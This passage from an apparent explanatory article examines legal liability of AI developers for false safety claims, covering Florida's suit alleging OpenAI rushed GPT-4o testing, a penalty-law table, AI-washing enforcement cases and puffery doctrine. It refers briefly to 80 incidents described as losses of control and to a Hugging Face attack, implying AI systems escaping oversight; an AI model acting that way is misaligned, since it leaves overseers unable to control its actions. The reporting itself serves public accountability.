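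Evidence for Florida's central allegations would therefore have to come from inside OpenAI. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI cut months of testing for GPT-4o to one week to launch a day before a Google product, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. If this happened, there should be emails, calendar entries and witnesses to confirm it. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT, and Myrow reports that 15 states have demanded that it preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack.

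Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in the California case could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial. Character.AI and Google settled the Setzer family's case, and a company with embarrassing documents has an extra reason to settle early. A settlement would benefit the public more if the state insisted that its terms include publishing the list of 80 incidents.

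### What a false safety statement can cost

Several laws besides the one Bonta is using make false assurances expensive, at least in principle.

| Law | False statements it covers | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
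| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | False statements in the reporting it requires | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Business statements likely to deceive the public | Up to $2,500 per violation, plus court orders and repayment |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | Usually an order first; more than $50,000 per violation for breaking it |
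| Securities law | Material falsehoods told to investors | Investors' losses and SEC penalties; up to 20 years in prison for deliberate fraud |

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a "large" developer under Senate Bill 53. The smaller penalty in the Unfair Competition Law can add up to more, because the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If a court counted only 80 losses of control, the two OpenAI defendants would together owe at most $400,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. A misleading safety assurance that millions of customers have read could therefore cost a company far more than the incident that exposed it.

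So far regulators have mostly pursued companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 over false claims about using AI. The FTC obtained $193,000 from DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines did most of them by hand. These cases are relatively easy to prove because the claims were about the present. A case against a developer that falsely claimed to have run a test would be similarly easy to prove.

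Vague statements carry much less legal risk than specific ones. American courts call general self-praise "puffery" and usually hold that no reasonable person relies on it, so Pusateri's sentence "We take misalignment seriously" is unlikely to make OpenAI liable. Senate Bill 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith protects honest mistakes, but it may also protect a company that avoided finding out the truth. A developer that wants to limit its liability can therefore replace "we monitor every test continuously" with "we are committed to robust monitoring", and readers should watch for such changes.

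Under a 1995 federal law, shareholders generally can't sue a listed company over a forecast that it accompanied with meaningful warnings. The law excludes initial public offerings, so the forecasts in Anthropic's offering had less protection than those in its later reports will have. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that an opinion in a share offering, such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate", can be illegal if the speaker doesn't hold it or leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten is giving an opinion of this kind. The best evidence against that executive would be an email giving colleagues a different number.
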